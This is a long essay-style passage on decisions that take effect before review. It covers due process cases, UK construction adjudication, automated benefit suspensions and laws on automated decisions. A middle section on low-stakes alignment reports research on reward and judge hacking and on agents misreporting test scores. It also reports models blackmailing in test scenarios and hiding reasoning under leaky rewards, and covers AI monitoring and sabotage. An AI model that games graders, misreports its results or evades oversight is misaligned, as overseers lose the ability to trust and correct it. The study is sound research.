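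The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991) that attaching Doehr's home before he was heard violated due process. Applying the *Mathews* factors, the Court weighed Doehr's interest mainly against DiGiovanni's, because the dispute was between private parties. Doehr could still live in the house, but an attachment makes a home harder to sell or borrow against, and can even put the owner in technical default on a mortgage. A judge also could not reliably assess a fistfight from one side's account, and DiGiovanni had not alleged that Doehr was about to sell the house or make it unavailable to pay a judgment.

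Connecticut offered a prompt hearing after the attachment, but the Court said a later hearing could not make up for what an owner lost in the meantime. The state also could not object to the cost of an earlier hearing, since it already promised one immediately after the attachment.

The Court contrasted *Doehr* with *Mitchell v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1974), where it had allowed a seller to have disputed goods seized without a prior hearing. The seller in *Mitchell* had a lien on the goods and had posted a bond, documents could largely prove the debt, and the buyer was entitled to an immediate hearing. Four of the nine justices in *Doehr* would have required a bond too, but not as a substitute for a hearing. Lawsuits in Connecticut commonly took four to seven years, and compensation at the end would do little for a parent who had been unable to borrow against the house for a child's education.

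### Paying first in construction disputes

The roofing clause described earlier binds only people who choose to use it. The UK's *Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996* went further by requiring construction contracts to provide for a fast process called adjudication. As enacted, the Act gives an adjudicator 28 days from referral to reach a decision. The party that referred the dispute can consent to another 14 days, and both parties can agree to a longer period after referral. The adjudicator must act impartially, and may investigate the facts and the law without waiting for the parties to raise them. The decision is binding until a court, an arbitrator or an agreement between the parties finally settles the dispute.

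The main argument for this system is that it protects cash flow. According to a UK Supreme Court press summary, the loser must comply in the meantime so that financial disputes do not hold up a project's money.

Adjudication works only if courts enforce decisions quickly, including wrong ones. In *Macob Civil Engineering Ltd v Morrison Construction Ltd*, an early case, Morrison refused to pay, arguing that the adjudicator had treated it unfairly, and asked the court to wait for an arbitration. Dyson (1999) enforced the decision. He acknowledged that many people would call the timetable "unreasonably tight, and likely to result in injustice", but said Parliament must have known this when it created "an intervening provisional stage". If judges corrected every mistake before ordering payment, a loser could delay paying by alleging one.

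Fenwick Elliott's case note *Macob Civil Engineering v Morrison Construction Limited* reports that Dyson was willing to enforce a decision even if the adjudicator had breached natural justice, the basic rules of fair procedure. Fenwick Elliott's *Carillion Construction Limited -v- Devonport Royal Dockyard Ltd* summarises a dispute in which Mr Justice Jackson reviewed the case law in 2005. Since *Macob*, courts have recognised two narrow exceptions, where the adjudicator exceeded their jurisdiction or seriously breached natural justice. Otherwise, courts must enforce decisions even if they contain errors of procedure, fact or law.

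Two 2025 cases from King, Cope and Churcher's practitioners' review in *Adjudication Update* (2026) show how these exceptions work. In one, the party seeking an adjudicator had made a false statement about a conflict of interest on the referral form, and the court held that the adjudicator had no jurisdiction. In the other, the loser complained that the adjudicator had gone on "a frolic of her own", meaning that she had decided on a basis the parties had no chance to address. The judge agreed that courts should intervene when an adjudicator does this, but found that this one had not. An adjudicator may therefore answer the parties' question wrongly, but may not answer a different question without hearing them on it.

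Losing parties often try these arguments. Cope, an adjudicator, faced jurisdictional challenges in 21 of the 39 disputes that did not end early. Thirteen of those challenges disputed Cope's power to decide the case, and Cope fully accepted three. King and colleagues report that the specialist court has fully enforced 77 per cent of decisions in cases with a reported judgment since 2011. The share of all decisions that take effect is probably higher, because losing parties who pay do not end up in court.

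### Large disputes and insolvent winners

Philip Boulding, the barrister who wrote Keating Chambers' *Construction Adjudication in the UK 25 Years on* (2023), originally expected people to use adjudication for small, separate issues. Parties instead began using it for full final accounts, which cover everything one side owes the other at the end of a project. In the *Carillion* dispute, according to isurv's *Carillion Construction Ltd v Devonport Royal Dockland [2005]*, the adjudicator received 29 lever-arch files and ordered Devonport to pay £10.6 million plus VAT within seven days. Devonport refused to pay, but lost in court and on appeal.

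Sir Peter Coulson, a judge who wrote a leading textbook on adjudication, said in 2015 that people had compared adjudication to a parallel universe where courts "solemnly" uphold rulings that nobody believes are right. But in 2021 he praised it as "the only game in town" for most construction disputes. These views are compatible because the disputes vary so much. For a subcontractor waiting for £50,000, a rough decision in 28 days may be much better than a careful one in three years. A rough decision is harder to defend when the documents fill 29 binders and the loser must pay £10 million within a week.

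A simplified procedure for disputes worth up to £100,000 handles this better. It caps the adjudicator's fee and limits each submission to one lever-arch file, and the adjudicator can move an unsuitable case to the ordinary process. But the ordinary process remains open to very complex disputes. In a 2022 survey, 40 per cent of users had suspected an adjudicator of bias at least once. This doesn't prove that adjudicators were biased, but people have more reason to care about bias when they must pay before anyone reviews the decision. Keating Chambers treats the small share of disputes that go on to court or arbitration as a sign that most outcomes are at least reasonable.

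Paying first is also risky if the winner becomes insolvent before a court reverses the decision. Bresco, an electrical contractor, went into liquidation in 2016. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2020), its liquidators wanted an adjudicator to decide their £219,000 claim against Lonsdale, another electrical contractor. Lonsdale said that Bresco owed it more than £300,000. Normally, when a company enters liquidation, the debts between it and another party are netted into a single balance.

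Suppose Lonsdale owes Bresco £219,000, Bresco owes Lonsdale £300,000, and Bresco's creditors receive 10p in the pound. If the debts are offset, Lonsdale pays nothing, claims the remaining £81,000 and receives £8,100. If Lonsdale has to pay the £219,000 first, it can claim the full £300,000 but receives only £30,000, which leaves it £189,000 out of pocket. The UK Supreme Court allowed insolvent companies to use adjudication, but as Watson Farley & Williams' *Harmony at last* (2020) notes, a party's insolvency may still prevent a court from enforcing the result.

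The US Supreme Court accepted much the same risk in *Goldberg*. The city had to keep paying welfare recipients while they waited for their hearings, even though those who lost would rarely be able to repay. The difference is probably in what happens to the person who goes without the money. Lonsdale's payment would go to a liquidator to divide among creditors, whereas a welfare payment might buy a family's food that week.

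### Suspending a benefit with software

American benefit law and British adjudication both let a decision take effect before a full hearing under similar conditions: the affected person has some chance to respond first, waiting would do real harm, money can make up for most of the loss if the decision is wrong, and a fuller hearing is available soon afterwards. Neither system fully meets all of these conditions. Disability recipients in the 1970s could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, and a British company may never recover money it paid to a winner that is insolvent.

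Suppose a state agency's software compares benefit claims with payroll records every night and suspends a claimant's next payment when it finds wages the claimant has not reported. None of the court cases in this section involved software, but the *Mathews* factors concern the stakes and the reliability of a procedure, so they are as useful for a program as for a caseworker.

The type of benefit matters most. If the payment is welfare for people with no other income, *Goldberg* requires a hearing first, however accurate the software is. If the benefit resembles disability insurance, the agency has a better argument for stopping payment after only an exchange of documents. That argument also depends on what the claimant disputes. Pay slips can show that the wages belong to someone with a similar name, but a claimant accused of lying about living with a partner who has a job should be able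 to answer in person, because pay slips can't show whether the claimant is lying.

The payroll match is also weaker evidence than the medical reports in *Mathews*. Doctors who had examined the patient wrote those reports and an official then assessed them, whereas a match between two databases may involve nobody who knows anything about the claimant. If half of the matches are wrong, the agency would pay only one ineligible person for each eligible person it protected by waiting. It should therefore check a random sample of matches, including ones that claimants would not have contested, before it suspends anyone's payments.

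Software weakens the common argument that safeguards cost too much to provide before acting. A program can send a warning as easily as it can suspend a payment. The warning should name the employer, the dates and the wages, so that the claimant knows what to disprove, and should allow a few weeks for a reply. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the agency had given Eldridge this kind of notice, and the majority relied heavily on it when deciding that he did not need an oral hearing before his benefits stopped.

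The agency could skip the warning in an emergency, but *Doehr* suggests it would need evidence about the particular claim. If forty new claims all direct payments to one recently opened bank account, the money may disappear within hours, and an immediate hold makes sense. A general concern about fraud would not justify the same treatment for someone whose reported wages are $200 too low.

After any suspension, the claimant needs a prompt hearing and full back pay. Back pay will not undo an eviction, so the suspension should also have an expiry date, like the court orders Bray recommends. It should end after perhaps 60 days unless someone has decided the case by then. Some ineligible people would then receive money they never repay. But the agency controls how quickly it holds hearings, so it has a much better chance of preventing that loss than a claimant has of avoiding the harm from a long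 wait.

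## How much harm can build up before a correction arrives?

An agency that suspends a benefit before it holds a hearing accepts some harm to people who turn out to be eligible. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the agency is wrong, how long its mistakes last and how many of them it ever corrects. The formula below combines these three factors. It is a simplification, not an established rule.

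The expected loss from acting now is

p[c(ht + R) + (1 − c)F]

The expected loss from waiting for the review is

Dt

The symbols mean the following:

- p is the probability that the decision is wrong;
- c is the correction probability;
- h is the harm per day while an error stands, and t is the number of days the review takes;
- R is the residual harm;
- F is the total harm if nobody ever corrects the error;
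- D is the average cost of each day's delay.

Like the Leubsdorf–Posner rule for injunctions, the formula compares expected harms, but it also allows for corrections that never come.

Suppose software flags claimants for suspension and is wrong about 5 per cent of them. A wrongful suspension costs the claimant 10 a day. If the agency corrects it after 30 days, the total cost is 400, including 100 for lasting harm such as late fees. If the agency never corrects it, the cost is 5,000, perhaps because the claimant loses a home. Delay costs 4 a day, so waiting 30 days costs 120.

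If the agency corrects 90 per cent of its errors, the expected loss from acting now is 0.05 × (0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 5,000) = 43, and the agency should act. If it corrects only 11.5 per cent, the expected loss is about 224, and it should wait. Acting and waiting have the same expected loss when it corrects about 57 per cent. Even at 90 per cent, more than half of the expected loss comes from the 10 per cent of errors it doesn't correct.

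The correction probability doesn't always matter. With these figures, the agency should act first if its error rate is below 2.4 per cent, even if it never corrects anything. If its error rate is above 30 per cent, it should wait even if it corrects every mistake.

Faster reviews can also give an agency less reason to act before it reviews a case. If the review takes 10 days instead of 30, errors do less harm, but the loss from waiting falls to 40, and the break-even value of c rises to about 0.88.

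The model leaves out the cost of reviews. Including it would favour acting first if few people contest their decisions. The model also leaves out reviewers' mistakes. A reviewer may reverse a correct decision that someone contests, or miss an error when reviewing in advance. If advance reviews missed one error in five and nobody found those errors later, the total for waiting would rise from 120 to 170, and the break-even value of c would fall to about 0.35.

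### Low-stakes alignment

When an AI system makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, its developers can correct individual decisions and also retrain the system on its past mistakes so that it makes fewer of them. In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "low-stakes" setting in which this might be enough. In this setting, no small group of decisions matters much, and people care only about the system's average performance over a long period.

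*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting to outline how a developer might argue that an AI research assistant is safe. The setting's definition includes three quantities. The maximum stake, ρ (rho), is the most that any one decision can change the total value at the end, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes account of a given one. T is the total number of decisions.

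The target is a total loss within O(ρk√T) of that of an aligned system, meaning one that does what people want. In other words, the difference is at most a fixed constant times ρk√T once T is large.

Suppose a customer service system can do at most $10 of damage with each reply, and retraining lags 1,000 replies behind. Up to $10,000 of damage can build up before retraining responds to an error. The setting is low-stakes only if $10,000 is small compared with the value of the whole deployment.

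### Why retraining can keep the loss small

The argument for the bound uses regret, the gap between the total value a system achieved and the total value a better system would have achieved.

Suppose an aligned system makes all T decisions, and we replace its decisions with the real system's one at a time, starting from the first. Each replacement changes the total loss by at most ρ, because the aligned system still makes all the later decisions. After T replacements, the changes add up to the whole regret. Developers can therefore reduce the total loss by reducing the loss from each decision, even though early decisions affect later ones. Without any learning, the regret could be as large as ρT.

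Suppose that after each decision, training nudges the system's parameters in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. Small nudges make the system learn slowly, while large ones make it overreact to the latest case. If the size of a nudge is η, the loss from slow learning is proportional to 1/η and the loss from overreacting is proportional to ηT. The total is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√T, which makes both losses proportional to √T. The regret is therefore of order ρ√T instead of ρT, before accounting for delay.

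The proof requires the loss to be convex, which means roughly that its graph is shaped like a bowl. A step downhill then always moves at least partly towards the best parameters. If the graph has several valleys, going downhill may lead to a poor one and stop there. The loss of a neural network has this shape, so the proof does not cover the AI systems that developers deploy.

Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway. If training can't find the best parameters, that limits an aligned network as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens the promise, because that model might still be worse than the caseworkers it replaced.

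Practice can also be better than theory suggests. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, points out that methods that repeatedly update a language model work remarkably well, although existing guarantees look pessimistic. Kang attributes this gap to the usual measure of regret, which also counts the randomness that training adds to make the model explore.

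### More delay and more decisions

Under Christiano's bound, doubling the delay before a correction arrives doubles the maximum total loss. Making 100 times as many decisions raises that maximum only tenfold, so the maximum average loss per decision falls to a tenth.

For a constant delay, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a tighter result, in which the best achievable regret is proportional to √(kT), where k is the delay and T is the number of decisions. Doubling the delay therefore raises this regret by about 41 per cent. A group of k separate learners can achieve this rate by taking turns, so that each sees the result of its last decision before it makes another. Each learner makes T/k decisions and has a regret proportional to √(T/k), so their combined regret is proportional to k√(T/k), which equals √(kT).

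The table uses the customer service example, with ρ = $10 and k = 1,000, and takes the unknown constant to be 1.

| Decisions (T) | Worst possible loss, ρT | Christiano's bound, ρk√T | Tighter bound, ρ√(kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 million | $10 million | about $316,000 |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $100 million | about $3.2 million |

After a million decisions, Christiano's bound would still allow for the system having got every reply wrong, with the maximum loss each time. The bound becomes useful only when the number of decisions, T, is much larger than k². The tighter bound becomes useful much sooner, though it also relies on convex losses.

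The harm also depends on the kind of feedback. A lender finds out whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it refused would have done so. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, study a similar problem, in which the learner sees only the loss from the choice it made. They split regret into a part due to learning and a part due to delay. In their bound, the learning part grows as the number of decisions to the power ¾, so 100 times as many decisions make it about 32 times as large, and its average per decision falls only to about a third.

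The problem is easier when the losses curve steeply enough. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a regret bound for this case that grows with the logarithm of the number of decisions, multiplied by the largest number of results outstanding at any time. If that largest number stays the same, going from 1 million to 100 million decisions raises the bound by only about a third.

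More frequent retraining isn't always worthwhile. *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, by Sima, Wu and colleagues, shows that for T decisions, a number of updates proportional to log T is usually enough if the cases all come independently from one unchanging source and some available model could get them all right. For a million decisions, log T is about 14. These conditions might roughly hold for software that reads postcodes on envelopes, but they don't hold for fraud detection, because fraudsters change their methods once a bank starts to catch them, and an old model keeps making mistakes until the bank retrains it.

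### Decisions that retraining cannot repair

A single decision can be catastrophic. If software opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant, retraining may prevent a second explosion but will not undo the first. In such cases, ρ is so large that the bound is not reassuring. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes learning purely by trying actions as "hopeless" here, because an untried action could lead to disaster. It proposes letting the system ask a supervisor for help. Dangerous decisions would then need approval in advance again, while the rest could still be corrected later, but someone or something has to recognise the dangerous ones before they take effect.

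Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails when stakes are high. As a partial remedy, they suggest checking several candidate actions before the system carries one out. They also propose a setup meant to keep the stakes low. An AI agent does research for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and then sends back a paper. The agent's developers check the paper and reset the data centre.

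Correcting decisions after they take effect can help if serious sabotage requires several bad actions. Suppose it takes five, and the checks miss a bad action once in every 1,000 actions. A run of 1,000 actions would contain one missed bad action on average, while a run of 10,000 would contain ten, more than the five needed. Short runs and resets therefore help prevent sabotage, but only if the agent can't coordinate its bad actions across runs.

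Harm can also build up through steps that nobody understands. In an interview with Filan, the host of an AI safety podcast, Christiano imagined a world that would "gradually drift off the rails" as people understood less of what was happening. Christiano compared them to a rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and can never find out why nothing happens, or who is responsible.

In principle, the low-stakes definition covers harm that builds up before a correction, because ρ includes a decision's long-run effects. A thousand small harms add up in the total regret, and a step that looks trivial but makes recovery impossible has a large ρ. But nobody can calculate those long-run effects, so people who can't understand the steps may believe that the stakes are low when they aren't, and may reward the system for harmful steps during retraining.

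An overseer may also fail to recognise ordinary errors. Buhl and colleagues account for this with a second term, which makes the bound O(ρk√T + ρε′T). Here ε′ is the largest share of decisions that a system can still get wrong after training has succeeded by its own standard. If ε′ is 1 per cent and each error costs the maximum of $10, these errors cost $100,000 after a million decisions and $10 million after 100 million. The $10 million is about three times the tighter bound on learning losses in the table. More retraining doesn't reduce this loss, because the training signal scores these errors as correct.

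Buhl and colleagues expect an overseer's random mistakes to cancel out over many examples, but consistent mistakes don't cancel out. Accidentally marking down some good answers mostly slows the system's learning, while always preferring a confident tone teaches the system to sound confident.

All of this also assumes that the system cannot falsify the feedback, stop the retraining or take control away from the people who run it, at least until the next correction takes effect. If it can do any of these things before then, k has no upper limit.

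### How long retraining takes in practice

The formulas treat k as a known number, but developers often don't know how long an error will survive. In April 2026 Anthropic published a risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company had checked its training environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) before using them, and had found many faults but missed others. In one case, a technical error gave the code that calculated rewards access to the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its reasoning if doing so earned a better score. The error affected about 8 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, and it had also been present when Anthropic trained two earlier models.

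Anthropic had believed that it had removed almost all of the leaks. Its August 2026 report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), revised the estimate for Mythos Preview to 5.1 per cent but found the same kind of leak in several later models. The correction arrived several generations of models after the error.

Even after developers find a problem, they may have good reasons to correct it slowly. Anthropic spent several months developing a fix for blackmail by its models in test scenarios. The quickest fix would have been to train on the test that revealed the behaviour, but a model can learn to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. The test would then be useless for finding the next problem. The company instead builds a simple new test that recreates the problem, and trains on data that differs from both tests. It does not train directly against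 its main monitoring and audits.

Developers without a perfect measure of good decisions have to choose between using all their feedback to correct errors faster and holding some back to check whether the correction worked. Christiano's argument avoids this trade-off by assuming such a measure. When stakes are low, holding some feedback back is usually worth the delay, because an error that nobody can detect does more harm than one that lasts another month.

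Retraining also may not return a model to its earlier state. In another case from the August report, Anthropic had written examples to teach a model to admit bad behaviour. Because of a bug, training rewarded the bad behaviour in the examples as well as the admission. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely to continue misbehaviour that someone had started on its behalf as Mythos Preview had been at a similar point. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but the company still restarted training from a copy saved before the faulty data. Further training is a compensating action and may leave traces of the error. Returning to the saved copy removed the bug's effect completely, and was possible because Anthropic noticed the problem before releasing the model.

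Other errors are discovered only after they have affected outsiders. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment that severe. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in successive models, and suspected that new training environments were the reason. Retraining may well be correcting the problem, but it doesn't help the people whose systems the earlier models had already entered.

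### When one AI system grades another

Developers often use one AI model, a judge, to grade another model's answers during training. Each grade is a provisional decision that changes the trained model immediately, though people may audit a sample of the grades days or weeks later. If the judge gives a wrong answer a high grade, training makes similar answers more common, so the error probability p can rise before the audit.

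Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how quickly this happens. Wang trained two small language models on primary-school mathematics problems, using a judge that could not see the correct answers to grade their work. Wang tested 12 pairings of model and judge and checked each model's true accuracy on 200 problems outside the training set.

In the pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate, the judge accepted more and more answers, but no model's average accuracy rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. With a judge of 3 billion parameters, the smaller model's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 per cent while its accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. With a weaker judge, its acceptance rate reached 100 per cent and its accuracy fell to 2 per cent. With the strongest judge, accuracy stayed about level.

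The wrong answers often looked ordinary. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge still passed the answer.

To check whether the judges' errors had caused these results, Wang repeated the training with grades based on the correct answers. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the errors had probably limited its improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain, perhaps because the training was too short, but it did not get much worse either, so the weak judges probably caused its earlier collapse.

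Wang counted a judge as half-fooled when the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen halfway from its starting level to 100 per cent. This took about 19 training steps in the fastest pairing and an estimated 192 in the slowest. Each step used 64 answers, so the judges were half-fooled after roughly 1,200 to 12,300 grades. A large training run could produce that many grades before anyone had arranged an audit.

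The experiments used small models, one kind of problem and judges that never changed, so the step counts don't carry over to the largest systems. More generally, the results support testing the judge before training starts, because judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the outset later accepted fewer wrong answers. A bigger gap in ability between the judge and the model did not reliably give more time, though 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of this gap from that of the judge's initial accuracy.

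The timing also depends on what the judge gets wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature. The trained model began to exploit this bias in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478.

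On a set of instruction-following tasks, the model began to exploit a bonus for certain words at about step 116, but took until about step 478 to exploit a bonus for praising its own answer. Ordinary training encouraged the favoured words from the start because they tended to appear in good answers, while self-praise tended to appear in poor ones. An auditor who checked the self-praise run at step 400 would probably have found nothing wrong, so one clean audit is weak evidence about the rest of a training run.

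The damage can exceed the benefit of the training. On a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with an unbiased judge. After training with a judge that rewarded self-praise, it scored 36.1.

Auditors also need human grades that nobody used to tune the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a 2026 account of self-improving agents, reports that a judge matched human grades 80 per cent of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54.

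The same work describes agents that reported a score of 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis tests, when the true figure in a clean environment was 68.1 per cent. The cheating was discovered because the agents had passed a test that was accidentally impossible. Auditors could include a few impossible cases on purpose, since a pass on any of them would show that something is wrong without anyone regrading the rest.

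A developer who relies on AI grades can schedule audits by training steps instead of by date, and save a copy of the model after each clean audit. The audits can be spaced well below the smallest number of steps in which a model learned to exploit the grader in trial runs. With 64 answers per step and an audit every 10 steps, going back to the last saved copy after a failed audit would discard the effects of 640 grades. If the problem had already begun by the previous audit but was too slight to detect, the developer would have to go back to an older copy.

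## Which laws and tribunals let automated decisions take effect first?

Several governments have rules on when software may decide a case before a person reviews it. Most of these rules depend on the kind of decision and on whether someone who objects can have a person review the case, and few set a standard of accuracy.

### Finland's right to a review

Since May 2023, chapter 8b of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has let public authorities issue decisions that no person has checked. The KEHA Centre, a state agency, uses software to issue the official statements that unemployment benefit payments depend on. Its *Automated decision-making* (2024) explains how the chapter applies to these statements.

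Section 53e allows automation only in matters that need no case-by-case consideration. In some, the law and the facts clearly lead to one answer. In others, the law leaves room for interpretation, but the authority has long decided such cases the same way. If part of a case needs judgment, an official can assess that part and leave the rest to the software. The authority must write its processing rules in advance, including rules for when a case goes to an official.

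Section 53f adds that an authority may automate a decision about a private individual only if that person can ask the same authority, or another under the same data controller, to correct the decision in full. This condition does not apply if the decision grants one party's request and does not concern anyone else. Under section 53g, the decision must state that it was automated and where to find the document that introduced the procedure.

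A jobseeker cannot appeal directly against the employment agency's statement. They can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or wait until the benefit payer relies on it and then appeal against the payer's decision, first to an appeals board and then to the Insurance Court. The law guarantees that someone can correct an error in the statement, but a jobseeker who takes the appeal route may go without money in the meantime.

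Finnish authorities do not use machine learning for these decisions. The KEHA Centre uses only rules-based logic and excludes probabilistic reasoning. Finnish Customs and Traficom, the transport and communications agency, also exclude learning AI. The employment agency must be able to show, for at least five years, which rules it applied to each case. Reviewers can recognise errors more easily because they can compare a decision with a written rule. They would have no such rule to consult for a neural network's decision, so Finland's experience is a better guide to ordinary software than to modern AI.

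Customs issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024 and automated about 98 per cent of them. It restricts its software more than section 53f requires. With few exceptions, the software can only accept what a customer has declared or asked for. If Customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. The main exceptions are requests to cancel an import declaration before clearance, which the software may refuse, and declarations that lapse because the customer did nothing.

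A similar rule applies to reviews. Since January 2024, Customs software has been able to grant a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, but only an official may refuse such a request or depart from what the customer asked for. Traficom does not automate reviews.

When only favourable decisions are automated, people don't have to contest a refusal that no official has considered. The remaining errors mostly favour the customer, who has no reason to report them. Customs therefore has officials handle some cases that software could decide, choosing them at random or by risk. A benefits agency could likewise automate approvals and leave suspensions to its staff, the reverse of the payroll-matching software described earlier. The approach is less suitable when an approval can hurt someone else, as a building permit can hurt a neighbour.

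### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision when an automated decision's expected impact is high enough. The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019 and has changed several times since. Departments determine a system's impact level with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose current guidance dates from May 2026.

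| Level | Score | Usual effects of a decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | Software |
| III | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | Only a person |

Reversibility is only one of many factors that decide a system's level, although the descriptions in the table suggest that it is the deciding one. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Reversibility and duration are covered by the 20 questions about impact, which are worth up to 52 points. A system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would reach 31 per cent, which is only Level II. It would need about 34 more points, for example for the sensitivity of its data or the design of its algorithm, before a person had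 to make the final decision.

Safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system that scores 95 points, or 56 per cent, is in Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to about 81 points, or 48 per cent, which is low enough for software to make the final decision. This is sensible if the safeguards include a quick and effective way to challenge decisions. But departments also earn mitigation points for consultations and privacy measures, which do little to help someone get a wrong decision reversed quickly.

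The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that has never studied how long the effects of its mistakes last can therefore get a lower score than one that has found they last for years. Until someone has checked, it would be safer to treat the effects of a provisional decision as long-lasting.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more duties for automated decisions that take effect first and can be corrected later. People would be able to override decisions at Levels I and II, and departments would have to make ways to challenge a decision "timely, effective, and easy to access". Departments would also record complaints and overrides and use them to find faults in the system. This would help them find errors that few people contest, since a handful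 of similar complaints could lead a department to check the other cases.

Canada's directive covers almost the reverse of what Finland's rules cover. Finland automates mainly simple cases and regulates how it does so, which gives authorities little room to use AI on harder ones. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that replace or assist human judgment, even if an officer makes the final decision, but leaves out software that applies simple legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. The directive therefore does not protect a person whom a simple program refuses because it has the wrong date of birth.

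The directive is also fairly weak. Mabkhout (2026), in *Directive*, a study of Canadian administrative rules, notes that the directive gives affected people no concrete remedy of their own and relies on internal sanctions. The government's register lists more than 400 AI systems that institutions are considering, building or using, but departments have published only 32 impact assessments, so the public can't see how most of these systems would score. Many of the systems may fall outside the directive, so the gap does not prove that departments are breaking the rules.

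### Article 22 and its successors

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is a general prohibition with three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Finland relies on the exception for decisions authorised by law. Under the other two, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

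A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever its software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation of her score, since the lender might not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have had to tell her.

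The judgment leaves open how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated. In its 2025 guidance, the Dutch regulator expects human assessors to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that European law says too little about the quality of human oversight, and that organisations should keep testing whether it works. Poor oversight could even leave the people affected worse off. If a bank adds an employee who approves every score, it might escape Article 22, and people would lose the right to contest that comes with it without any more errors being corrected.

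The UK has moved further towards letting automated decisions take effect first. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which the UK had inherited from the EU, with Articles 22A to 22D. Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* describes the change as relaxing the general prohibition. Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone if they tell people about them, let people respond and contest them, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

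Under the old rule, a lender could automate a refusal only if an exception applied, and it also had to let the applicant contest the result. Under the new rule, the applicant usually has only the right to contest, so the case for letting refusals take effect first depends much more heavily on how many wrong refusals applicants contest.

California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar exchange. Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* reports that consumers will be able to opt out of some automated decisions and ask for human review. For many decisions, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. Businesses must comply from January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California CPPA adopts final ADMT regulations as Netherlands issues human intervention guidance*. The exchange is fair to consumers only if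 the appeal is about as easy to use as the opt-out it replaces.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22. At present, a company that relies on the contract exception may have to explain why a person could not have made the decision instead. The proposal would widen the exception by letting the company use software even if a person could have decided, and it would keep the right to contest. The Council adopted the Commission's separate amendments to the EU's AI Act on 29 June 2026. As Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, those amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027. The postponed duties include human oversight, so applicants for credit will depend mainly on Article 22 until then.

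### Complaints about online platforms

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a human only when a user complains about a decision. An online platform may use software to remove a post or suspend an account with no person involved. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means. Small companies are mostly exempt.

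This suits the volume and speed of online moderation. A threat or a scam can spread within minutes, and a platform can usually restore a post it removed by mistake. Six months is also far longer than the fourteen days in the roofing clause, so a user who was ill or away can still complain. But restoring a post about an election after the vote does its author little good, and the Act does not require a person to review such a post before the platform removes it.

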